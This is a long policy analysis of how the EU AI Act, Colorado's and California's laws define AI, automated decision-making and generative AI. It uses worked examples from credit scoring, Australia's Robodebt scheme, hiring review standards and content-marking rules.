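An applicant earns €40,000, spends 30% of it on debts and has missed one payment. Income contributes −1.2, debts contribute +1.2 and the missed payment contributes +0.8, so z is −1.7. The logistic function converts this into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.7) ≈ 0.15

The model therefore estimates a 15% chance of default. If the bank rejects everyone above 10%, this applicant gets no loan. Without the missed payment, z would be −2.5 and the probability about 8%, so the bank would approve the loan. The applicant can see that the missed payment made the difference, which is the industry's point about transparency.

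On one reading, the Act does not cover the score. The Commission names logistic regression in paragraph 42 and says such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, a reason that seems to apply to the method itself. It would also be odd to exclude a system that approximates a logistic regression but cover the regression itself. Lenders have used the method for decades, so it passes the age test. Recital 12 contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems", a phrase that could describe a formula with four numbers.

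On one reading, the bank's score stays within the Act because it predicts what a person will do, rather than speeding up an optimisation problem. The algorithm optimises only when it looks for the best coefficients, and the same is true of a neural network. ICCL adds that paragraph 45 justifies the first exclusion by distinguishing improvements in computational performance from "adjustments of their decision making models". In its view, a regression that helps decide who receives a public benefit involves adjusting a decision-making model, so the Act covers it. The same reasoning would apply to a regression that helps decide who receives a loan.

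Paragraph 45 is not conclusive, because it concerns systems that adjust themselves automatically, and the bank's coefficients stay fixed once the model is in use. ICCL's reading is more convincing if "adjustments" includes the original fitting of the model. ICCL has a stronger argument from recital 12, that any one of the recital's three marks of inference (learning, reasoning or modelling) is enough to go beyond basic data processing. The bank's algorithm learned its coefficients from past loans, which are labelled examples like those behind the spam filter that the Commission uses to illustrate machine learning. The Commission's own account of basic data processing, in paragraph 46, excludes learning at any stage, so the bank's score doesn't fit that description either.

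The second reading fits the Act better, but the first is a more natural reading of the reference to regression in paragraph 42. If the guidelines conflict with the Act, the Act prevails, because the guidelines are not binding. A bank that treats its score as outside the definition is therefore relying on one ambiguous sentence, although a national authority might well interpret it the same way.

The answer may matter less for scores already in use. The European Commission confirms in its 2026 draft that the concession for high-risk systems already on the market or in service also covers banks. The existing test for material changes to credit models under capital rules will be relevant to whether a redesign ends that concession. A bank could therefore keep an old regression for years under either reading. The dispute matters most for scores that lenders introduce or redesign after 2 December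 2027.

### Replacing the regression with boosted trees

Now suppose the bank replaces the regression with boosted decision trees, trained on the same 50,000 loans and the same three inputs. A decision tree sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed a payment. Boosting builds many small trees in turn, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

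A model with only two trees might start every applicant at a score of −2.5. The first tree adds 0.5 for anyone who has missed a payment. The second adds 0.3 if the person has missed a payment and also spends more than a quarter of their income on debts. The applicant from the earlier example again reaches −1.7, which the logistic function converts to 15%.

The trees can find that a missed payment is a worse sign in someone with heavy debts, a pattern the regression missed. But the model no longer has a single coefficient for missed payments. Although two trees are easy to follow, real models often have hundreds, and an auditor can't check them by reading one line of arithmetic.

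Boosted trees are a machine-learning method, and the exclusions don't mention them. A bank that had read paragraph 42 as excluding its regression would therefore go from no duties under the Act to all the duties for a high-risk system if it switched to boosted trees. DLA Piper warns of this kind of change and asks for clearer rules on when a later modification brings a system into scope. Under ICCL's reading, both models are AI systems, though the switch could still end the protection for a score already in use.

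| How the bank produces the score | If paragraph 42 excludes regression | If paragraph 42 covers only optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| An employee chooses the coefficients by judgement | Not AI | Not AI |
| Logistic regression learns them from past loans | Not AI | AI, high-risk |
| Logistic regression uses inputs that a neural network generates | Probably AI, high-risk | AI, high-risk |
| Boosted trees learn from past loans | AI, high-risk | AI, high-risk |

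The table assumes that the bank uses the score for ordinary consumer loans. Its third row is based on a concession by the German Banking Industry Committee that a regression can be part of an AI system if other components generate its inputs or regular retraining changes how it decides. The consultancy Advisense reads the definition slightly more broadly in *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025). It expects a regression with hand-picked variables and fixed coefficients to fall outside the definition, but not a model that selects its variables automatically.

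Technology's Legal Edge, another law blog, objects to any boundary between such similar techniques. It points out that a single neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and normalises the result, much as a regression does. The blog says the boundary creates a regulatory "cliff edge" and would prefer duties that increase with a system's adaptability and autonomy. Such duties would help the banks, since the regression does not adapt. They would also be lighter for boosted trees that no longer learn after release, however hard those trees are to explain.

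The boundary may still have a useful effect. If regressions are outside the Act, lenders have a reason to keep models that auditors and applicants can understand. But they also have a reason to keep an older score when a newer one would predict defaults better and so let them refuse fewer people who could have repaid. If the boosted trees perform no better than the regression, the bank could try to exclude them too under paragraph 49 by arguing that logistic regression is a "basic statistical learning rule", a phrase the Commission has not defined.

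### The 2026 draft guidelines and the Court

Lenders hoped that the European Commission would settle the matter in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published on 19 May 2026. But in paragraphs 8 and 9, the Commission only confirms that the definition of AI is the first test and that not every automated decision-making system meets it. It then refers readers back to C(2025) 5053.

The chapter on credit scoring does not mention logistic regression. One of its examples of a high-risk system uses a person's income and payment behaviour to produce a number for their creditworthiness, much like the three-input score. But the example begins with the words "An AI system", so it does not answer the lenders' question of whether such a score is AI. A life insurance example also takes it as given that the system is AI, and that system relies on mortality tables to assess applicants. This does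 not make the tables themselves AI, but Hadjistyllis asked in July for confirmation that they are not.

AFME found a case where the Commission appears to have skipped the first test. In paragraph 225(c) of the draft, the Commission considers whether Article 6(3) exempts a calculator that works out a student's grade as a weighted average. The exemption matters only for AI systems, and AFME argues that the calculator "infers nothing, learns nothing". If the weights are fixed in advance, AFME is right, and the calculator counts as basic data processing, as the spreadsheets do.

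AFME also proposed that if the Commission decides that traditional statistical models are AI, it should at least not treat them as high-risk. AFME cites a 2026 opinion of the European Central Bank that highly explainable models should not be treated as high-risk solely because of how they are used. This would reduce the regulatory burden while still accepting that a regression learns from data. But the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, whatever the model. It makes an exception for fraud detection but not for simple models, and guidelines alone could hardly add one.

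The industry is not confident that its preferred reading will last. In April 2026, the German Banking Industry Committee said there were signs that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, might extend the definition to common statistical methods. It also said that some national authorities were having difficulty interpreting the definition. Two months later, DLA Piper wrote that financial companies were still struggling to establish which of their systems qualify and where one system ends and the next begins.

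The Commission could make paragraph 42 clearer, but only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(1) means. For example, a lender could challenge an authority's decision that its regression model was a high-risk system, and the national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. As of early December 2026, the Court does not appear to have ruled on this question, and the Commission does not appear to have revised its guidelines on the definition.

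## The case for regulating automated decisions instead of AI

From January 2027, Colorado law will treat the three-input credit score the same way whether the bank's analysts chose the coefficients by judgement, fitted a regression or trained boosted trees. All three versions process personal data and produce a score that helps decide who gets a loan, which is enough to meet the state's definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The bank therefore won't have to work out whether logistic regression is AI.

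The argument for regulating automated decisions is that a bad decision does the same harm whether or not the software behind it is AI. An applicant who is denied a loan is no better off because a person wrote the formula. If the law's purpose is to protect people from bad decisions, it should apply to any software that influences those decisions, and nobody needs to define AI.

### Schuett's objection to the term "AI"

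In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Schuett (2019) argues that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. He derives six requirements for a legal definition, mostly from EU and US legal principles. The definition must not cover too much or too little, and it must be precise. People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, officials should be able to apply it with the information they usually have, and it should still work as technology changes.

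In a later revision of the paper, Schuett tested existing definitions against this list, including the OECD's from 2019 and the European Commission's from 2021. He concluded that they fail the first three requirements and clearly meet only the last. They cover too much, including game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some also cover too little. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians would not count as AI. Schuett admits that his scoring is subjective.

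One objection is that laws are full of vague words and courts manage to apply them. Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is an extreme case, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. The dispute over logistic regression supports his argument, because the EU definition has applied since February 2025 and banks still do not know whether it covers logistic regression, one of their most common models.

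Schuett recommends that legislators start with the risk they want to reduce and define a law's scope by the causes of that risk: how developers build a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. He prefers to combine these, as in a law on facial recognition systems that rely on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and are used for law enforcement.

His argument therefore supports only part of Colorado's approach. He rejects the word "AI" but thinks the method matters, and he criticised the 2021 proposal for treating all its listed techniques alike. In his view, a recruiting tool based on a simple statistical approach would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning. To justify covering any software, supporters need a case in which a simple method did serious harm.

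### Robodebt

One example is Australia's Robodebt, the common name for the Income Compliance Program, which the government used to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, says it began as a pilot in early 2015. The program covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

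Benefits depended on how much a person earned each fortnight. The agency compared the income people had reported with the tax office's records. If nobody explained a difference, the agency calculated some debts by averaging the tax office's figure over the period.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports nothing and claims benefits. Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaging spreads it evenly:

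A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

On paper, she now earned A$1,000 in every fortnight when she told the agency she had earned nothing.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. An invented benefit, for example, might pay A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. With no income, the woman was entitled to the full A$600, but with an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$200. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

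The same formula gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the later inquiry explains that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. Averaging worked especially poorly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

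The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and does not explain the difference.

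The royal commission began work in 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable" way to determine entitlement.

Robodebt weakens one of the main arguments for leaving simple software unregulated, which is that people can understand how it works. The EU's AI Act targets systems that are opaque or unpredictable, and Robodebt was neither. Anyone could have calculated the woman's debt by hand. The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019.

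The Federal Court found Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawful under existing law, but only in late 2019, almost five years after the pilot began. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The case for a new law is that a duty to explain each debt and let the person check it would have applied from the first letter.

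The EU definition would not have covered the averaging. The software was machine-based, and its output, a debt, influenced its surroundings. But people wrote the whole formula, so it does not meet the test of inference. The software closely resembles the European Commission's own examples of what falls outside the definition, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by using last week's average. The Act lists some decisions about public benefits as high-risk, but only when they involve an AI system.

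If the agency had instead trained a model on payslips to estimate how people's earnings vary over the year, that model would have been an AI system. It would probably have made fewer mistakes than averaging did, but the Act would have imposed its high-risk duties on the model and not on averaging.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado originally took an approach closer to the EU's. Its 2024 statute, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. Its central term was "high-risk artificial intelligence system", and it required developers and deployers of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions. The law applied only to AI, so Robodebt's arithmetic would probably have fallen outside it.

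Companies complained more about the second half of the test, which required the AI system to be a "substantial factor" in the decision. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a system met this standard if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering it. A tool could therefore qualify even if it didn't change the decision in a particular case. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry warned the cost would lead companies to avoid doing business in the state.

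Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Software no longer has to be AI to be covered, so the law includes hand-written scripts and simple formulas. But the software's output must now affect the outcome of the decision, which excludes some tools that the 2024 law would have covered.

The legislature also removed most of the heavier duties. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among those removed. The remaining duties mainly concern documentation, notice, explanation, correction and human review.

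PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from the technology to the outcomes it produces. That description fits the new law's scope better than its duties, because the law sets no standard of accuracy or fairness for those outcomes. Colorado's separate anti-discrimination laws still apply to them, and a court would divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

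### What Colorado's definitions include

The Colorado General Assembly excluded fourteen technologies by name from the definition of ADMT, most of them infrastructure such as databases, web hosting and anti-virus software. Spreadsheets are also excluded, but only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. The spreadsheet exclusion therefore depends partly on the method used, although the rest of the law applies regardless of method.

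The definition excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. This protects the maker of a general chatbot, but probably not an employer who uses the chatbot to rank job applicants despite those terms, because the employer then intends it for a consequential decision.

The law's list of consequential decisions also includes education and covers pay as well as hiring. A price or other term can count if it is bad enough to limit or effectively deny access. The law excludes advertising, content moderation, routine scheduling, cybersecurity and fraud prevention.

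Even then, the software must materially influence the decision, and incidental or clerical uses do not count. If an employer buys a scoring tool but the recruiter never opens the scores, the tool has not influenced the decision.

### Robodebt under Colorado's law

If a Colorado agency adopted Robodebt's formula, the software would be ADMT because it would process personal data (the tax record) and compute a debt. The statute excludes calculators without defining them, so the agency might claim that exclusion, although matching tax records against benefit claims to produce debts goes far beyond what a desk calculator does.

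The decision would probably be consequential as well. A debt notice depends on a finding that the person was not eligible for money already paid, and eligibility for public benefits is on the list. The agency's better argument would be that it was preventing fraud. That argument should fail because the woman in the example reported her income truthfully, but the exclusion is broad and covers "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". The last test is easily met because the output would decide whether she owed money and how much.

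It is less certain that the law binds the agency. A deployer is "a person doing business in Colorado", which describes a company better than a government agency. But the law lists public benefits as a covered area, which would be odd if it never applied to the agencies that pay them. The law would more easily cover a contractor that makes decisions on the agency's behalf.

If the law did apply, the woman would have a good chance of exposing the mistake. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require deployers to identify any inference behind an adverse decision and the personal data that produced it. Her letter would have to explain that the agency had inferred earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight from a yearly total of A$26,000, so she could see at once what was wrong.

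Correcting it would be harder. The right to correct data covers factual errors but not "opinions, predictions, scores". Her yearly total was accurate, and the agency could argue that the average was a prediction. She would then need the right to human review, which requires a trained reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Her payslips would settle the matter. But deployers have to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is an odd standard to apply to a public body.

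The law would not stop the agency from using the formula on the next person. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the deployer sixty days to fix the problem. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The attorney general's rules and xAI's lawsuit

The attorney general, Phil Weiser, must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Rules on the meaning of "materially influence" are optional, but many businesses and other groups asked for them. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published on 11 August, sets out two possible standards and invites comments on which to adopt. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice will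 determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

In its revised draft of 6 October, the department chose Standard 2, the more lenient option. In the cover letter, it promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that such a promise does not bind the attorney general. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups pressed for further changes at the hearing on 26 October. The department appears not to have published final rules by early December.

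xAI's lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. The company sued in April 2026 over the 2024 statute, and Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce that statute over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. The replacement has a different scope and different duties, so a ruling on the 2024 statute would not automatically decide its fate.

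### California's higher threshold

California's regulations on ADMT take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid the regulations by involving a person with the right knowledge and authority, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that this person must also analyse any other relevant information. If a manager can overrule the software but looks only at its score, the business is still using ADMT.

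California's list of decisions is also shorter. It omits insurance and public benefits, so the rules would not cover a scheme like Robodebt in California, regardless of how much humans were involved. In the remaining areas, the rules cover only decisions to provide or deny something. If a landlord's software leads to a much larger security deposit but the tenant still gets the flat, Colorado's law may apply, while California's rules probably do not.

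California's rules give stronger rights to fewer people. A business must generally explain how its ADMT works before using it on someone, and must either let the person opt out or let them appeal the decision to someone who can overturn it. Exceptions include some hiring tools that assess ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. A business can also avoid granting these rights by putting a qualified person in charge of each decision.

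### Adding a human reviewer

Some threshold is necessary because almost every office decision now involves a computer at some point, and a law that covered them all would give people too many notices. It also makes sense to regulate software less strictly when a competent person has studied the evidence and made the decision. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wants Colorado to presume that a general-purpose AI tool is outside the law whenever a human retains full authority, even if that person refers to the tool's output.

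Giving a person authority over a decision is easy, but proper review takes time. If an employer receives 1,000 applications and a recruiter spends five minutes on each, the work takes about 83 hours. If the recruiter instead spends ten seconds confirming each of the software's scores, it takes less than three. In either case, the employer can truthfully say that a human made every decision. New York City's hiring law raises the same problem because it also depends on how far a tool displaces human discretion.

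Colorado's two proposed standards would instead presume that a score, rank or recommendation materially influenced the decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it before deciding, and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer could then try to rebut the presumption.

Standard 1 covers an output unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. To argue that the effect was this small, the employer could show, for example, that the recruiter recorded a judgement before seeing the score. Standard 2 can exclude an output if other information played a "significantly larger role". The employer can rely on a recruiter who understood the subject, independently reviewed substantial information and had authority to decide, even if they saw the score first.

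The table applies these tests to an applicant whom the software scored poorly and the employer then rejected.

| What the recruiter did | Colorado, Standard 1 | Colorado, Standard 2 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the software sent the rejection | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Looked only at the score and confirmed it | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Read the score and the CV, then agreed with the score | Probably covered | Probably not covered, if the CV mattered much more | Not covered |
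| Recorded a decision before seeing the score | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The California column assumes that the business is large enough for the state's rules to apply and that the recruiter knows how to use the score and can overrule it. A pure rubber stamp fails all three tests. The tests differ on the third row, which is also the hardest to judge from outside. A recruiter who sees a score of 23 out of 100 before opening a CV may read the CV less generously and sincerely believe that the score made no difference.

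Crenshaw makes the opposite objection, arguing that the presumption confuses correlation with causation because a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software also triggers it. If a recruiter and a tool each rejected 80% of applicants independently and at random, the tool would have rejected about 80% of the people the recruiter turned down. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of influence. But an applicant cannot know how the recruiter reached the decision, while the employer can keep records, so a rebuttable presumption places the burden of proof on the party with access to the evidence.

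Robodebt illustrates a further weakness of Standard 2. Suppose an official with authority over benefits receives the A$5,200 debt, opens the woman's tax record and sees A$26,000 of income, while her claim form shows none. The official concludes that the debt is correct and approves it. The agency could argue that the official had reviewed substantial information besides the software's output and that this information supported the outcome. Yet the official has repeated the software's mistake, because a yearly total cannot show when she earned the money. To catch the error, a reviewer would need evidence that the software had not used, such as payslips.

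The US Chamber of Commerce also wants Colorado to exempt tools that apply criteria people set in advance, including "if-then" cut-off rules, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. This exemption would undermine the law's purpose more than either standard would. Robodebt applied criteria that people had set in advance, so the exemption could remove it from the law regardless of any human review. It would also bring back much of the EU's exclusion for rules written by people, in a law meant to apply whatever method a tool uses.

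Consumer groups think the rules are already too easy to avoid. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the October hearing that many of the draft provisions would let deployers keep escaping responsibility for harm. One reason for concern is that companies decide for themselves whether they meet the threshold. An employer that decides its recruiters are involved enough does not have to send the notice, so rejected applicants may never learn that software scored them. They then have no reason to complain, and the attorney general has little reason to check how carefully the recruiters read the CVs.

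Colorado could reduce the incentive to add a reviewer by setting different thresholds for different duties. The advance notice it requires costs little, because a prominent sign or a link near the application form is enough. The state could require that notice whenever a score or ranking reaches the person making a consequential decision, and keep the stricter test for explanations and human review, which cost more. An employer might still avoid the more expensive duties by adding a reviewer, but it would have to tell applicants about the software.

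## Definitions of generative AI by what a system produces

Laws on automated decisions do not cover every way that software can harm people. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a fraud that cost a multinational company $25.6 million in Hong Kong. The victim joined a video call in which every other participant was a fake, including the chief financial officer who ordered the transfers. The harm came from pictures and voices that seemed real, and the software made no decision about anyone.

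Supporters of an output-based definition argue that the law should identify generative AI by the text, images, audio or video it produces. They are concerned about deception and copying. For example, a system trained on an illustrator's drawings might produce pictures that compete with hers. Both risks depend on what the system produces, so the definition can stay the same when engineers change their methods.

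The committee accepts the objection that people forged photographs long before generative AI existed, but replies that convincing fakes used to require great effort and talent, and now anyone can make them in an instant. That is a reason to treat AI separately, as both the EU and California do. Under their rules, software must first qualify as AI before its output matters, so a fake that someone makes by hand in a photo editor carries no duties. The AI test is easier to defend here than in a law on hiring or loans, because the main duty is to mark content as artificial, and the mark shows where the content came from, not whether it is true.

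### The EU's conditions for marking

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark the output of generative systems in a format that software can read, and to make a means of detecting the mark available. Paragraph 56 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

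- The software must be an AI system under the Act's general definition.
- It must be able to generate synthetic content or manipulate existing content.
- The content must be audio, image, video or text.
- No exception may apply. The exceptions cover help with standard editing, changes that do not substantially alter the input, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

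The general definition of an AI system lists outputs only as examples, but the list in Article 50(2) is exhaustive. The Commission interprets its four terms broadly. Text is a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and understand. An image is static visual information, and audio is any sound people can hear, including instrumental music. Video is a sequence of images over time, with or without sound, and includes virtual reality. A three-dimensional mesh, the digital skeleton of an object, does not need a mark, but the finished picture does.

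The first condition again depends on how the software works. Suppose a newspaper publishes a weather paragraph every morning. The paragraph needs no mark if a programmer's template inserts the day's temperatures into fixed sentences, but Article 50(2) applies if a language model writes it, even if the wording is identical.

Content that is only partly artificial can count as synthetic. For example, a magazine cover that combines a real photograph with an AI-generated background is synthetic content if the AI's contribution goes beyond standard editing.

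### What needs no mark

The European Commission bases its exclusions on the purpose of the rule, which is to help people distinguish artificial content from other content. It excludes these outputs:

- source code, including configuration files and any comments that form part of the code
- short sequences such as single words, image captions and labels on buttons
- messages between machines that no person sees, such as anti-spam signals
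- intermediate material in closed industrial or product development, such as a test scene for an animated film, although the final version needs a mark.

Software that only selects or arranges existing content, such as a tool that builds music playlists, is also outside the rule.

The exclusion for code covers markup languages, including HTML, which is used for web pages. If someone asks a chatbot for a complete web page containing a false news story, the file is code, but visitors to the page read ordinary prose. The Commission describes code as content "intended to be interpreted, compiled or executed by a computing system". That description fits the file better than the story, so the story should still count as text.

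The exclusion for captions is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the rule. A false caption can make a genuine photograph of a military exercise look like proof of an invasion. But short text is difficult to mark. One method makes a language model favour words from a secret list containing half its vocabulary. Suppose marked text takes 75% of its words from the list, while ordinary text takes 50%. A marked four-word caption would contain three listed words, but an unmarked one would contain at least three about 31% of the time by chance. A marked 200-word article would contain 150 listed words, seven standard deviations above the roughly 100 expected by chance, so a detector would almost never confuse marked and unmarked articles.

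A separate, narrower exemption covers business uses where the output is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals may see it, and the company does not intend to share it externally.

### Deepfakes and conversations

The marking rule applies to both harmless and harmful content because a provider cannot know what each user will do with a system. An AI-generated cartoon of a dragon therefore needs the same kind of hidden mark as a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe.

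Article 50(4) deals with deception more directly by requiring deployers to label deepfakes in a way people can see or hear. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deepfake must closely resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and must falsely appear authentic or truthful. The video of the mayor therefore needs a label, unlike the dragon. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility.

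But a person who uses AI for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. If a teenager makes the video of the mayor and posts it for fun, the Act does not require a visible label. Viewers would have to rely on someone checking for the provider's hidden mark.

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that communicate directly with people in a genuine two-way exchange, regardless of the content they produce. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A bank's assistant could be covered even if it only chose among answers employees had written in advance. Its answers would probably not need to be marked as AI-generated, because the assistant would be reproducing existing text.

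### General-purpose AI models

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines by the range of tasks they can perform rather than by the kind of content they produce. A model is the trained component inside a product. A chatbot is a system, and the language model behind it may serve hundreds of other products. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses the amount of computation used to train a model as an indicator. Developers can calculate this from their hardware and training time, but it is an imperfect guide because a model that only forecasts the weather could also take a great deal of computation to train.

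The duties also differ. According to the European Commission, the code of practice for these models covers what providers tell authorities and the companies that build on the models, as well as transparency about training data. The marking rules concern people who see or hear the output.

This arrangement suits models that many other companies use, but it works less well for the problem of copying. Suppose a start-up trains a model on thousands of recordings and sells it as a generator of piano music. The start-up must mark the audio under Article 50(2). But if the model can do nothing else, it is probably not general-purpose, in which case the start-up has no duty under these rules to publish a summary of its training data. A pianist whose recordings it used has the same reason to want that summary whether or not the model can do other things.

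### "Derived synthetic content" in California

Under California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), an AI system is generative if it can produce "derived synthetic content", meaning output that imitates its training data in structure and characteristics. The statute's examples are text, images, video and audio. AB 2013, a 2024 California law on training data, uses nearly the same definition.

A model trained on photographs of birds to produce new bird photographs is generative, because its output shares the structure of the originals, with feathers, beaks and natural light. A model trained on the same photographs to name the species outputs only a word such as "robin". A court would be unlikely to call that label derived synthetic content, although it arguably resembles the species labels in the training data. The committee similarly distinguishes generative AI from "predictive AI", such as the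 software that recommends programmes on Netflix.

California's definition is narrower than the EU's in one respect because it refers to training data. Article 50(2) could apply to long reports written by a medical expert system, but the system would not be generative AI under California's definition because it has no training data to emulate.

Some developers might also make the weak argument that their models have moved beyond their training data, for instance because trial and error with human feedback changed how they write. The statute refers to structure and characteristics, and such a model still writes grammatical sentences like those it learned from.

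### California's marking rules after SB 1000

Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that an amendment in October 2025 postponed the start of SB 942 by seven months, to 2 August 2026. SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, removed SB 942's threshold of a million monthly users.

Under the text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a covered provider is now anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A student who puts an image generator on a public website therefore has the same duties as a company with hundreds of millions of users. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a month without compliance could cost $150,000.

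The lower threshold closes a gap, because a site with few visitors can still generate fake nude images of schoolchildren. It also covers many small developers whose tools have never deceived anyone. TechNet, a technology industry group, asked for a clear exemption for business uses, but the final text has none. The main exemption for entertainment once included television, streaming and films, but now covers only video games without user-generated content, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

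A provider must embed hidden data in its output, as far as technically feasible, and offer a free tool to read it. The data must identify the provider, the system and the time, and state whether the system created or altered the content. SB 1000 dropped an earlier duty to let users add a visible label. The bill's author argued that such labels imply that everything without one is authentic. A campaign group, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both points are reasonable, but hidden data helps only people who use the tool or a platform that displays the result.

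These duties cover images, video and audio, but not text. TechInformed points out that the definition still includes text generators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that it was much less clear how to watermark text than images or video.

A definition based on output can also cover content that deceives nobody. Some people with ALS or cerebral palsy type what they want to say, and software speaks it in an artificial voice. Disability Rights California warned that marking this speech would misrepresent a person's own words as synthetic and might reveal their disability. California responded with an exemption, lasting until 2029, for systems designed primarily as assistive technology. The EU does not require marks when such software only transforms what the person wanted to say, because the meaning stays the same.

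### Training data and the xAI lawsuit

AB 2013 uses California's output-based definition to address copying. Since 1 January 2026, developers of publicly available generative AI have had to publish a summary of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary covers twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer licensed it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law has no size threshold and covers systems released since 1 January 2022. It exempts systems that serve only security or aircraft operation, and defence systems available only to a federal entity.

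An illustrator could use a summary to learn which image collection a developer used and when the developer gathered it, but she might not learn whether the collection contained her drawings, because the law does not expressly require a list of individual works.

AB 2013's output-based definition covers the right systems if an artist fears competition from imitations, but too few if she objects to any use of her work without permission. For example, a company could train a model on her drawings to estimate auction prices, and AB 2013 would not require a summary of the training data because the model produces only a number.

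xAI also sued California, in late 2025, to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013. It argues that the summaries are compelled speech, that they would reveal trade secrets and that the statute is too vague. California replies that they are factual, high-level descriptions of a product. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continued, because the company had not shown that it was likely to win, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

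The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal against that refusal on 18 November. According to Popular AI, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty remains in force. The speech and trade-secret claims concern what developers must disclose, not which systems count as generative, so a victory for xAI on those grounds could weaken AB 2013 without changing the definition in the AI Transparency Act.

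### Four systems compared

The table assumes that all four products learned from data, that the public can use them in both places and that their developers released them after January 2022. The chatbot, translation tool and code assistant produce no images or sound.

| System | EU: must the provider mark the output? | EU: is the model inside general-purpose? | California AB 2013: must the developer summarise its training data? | California AI Transparency Act: must the provider mark the output? |
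|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Image generator | Yes | Depends on its range of tasks | Yes | Yes |
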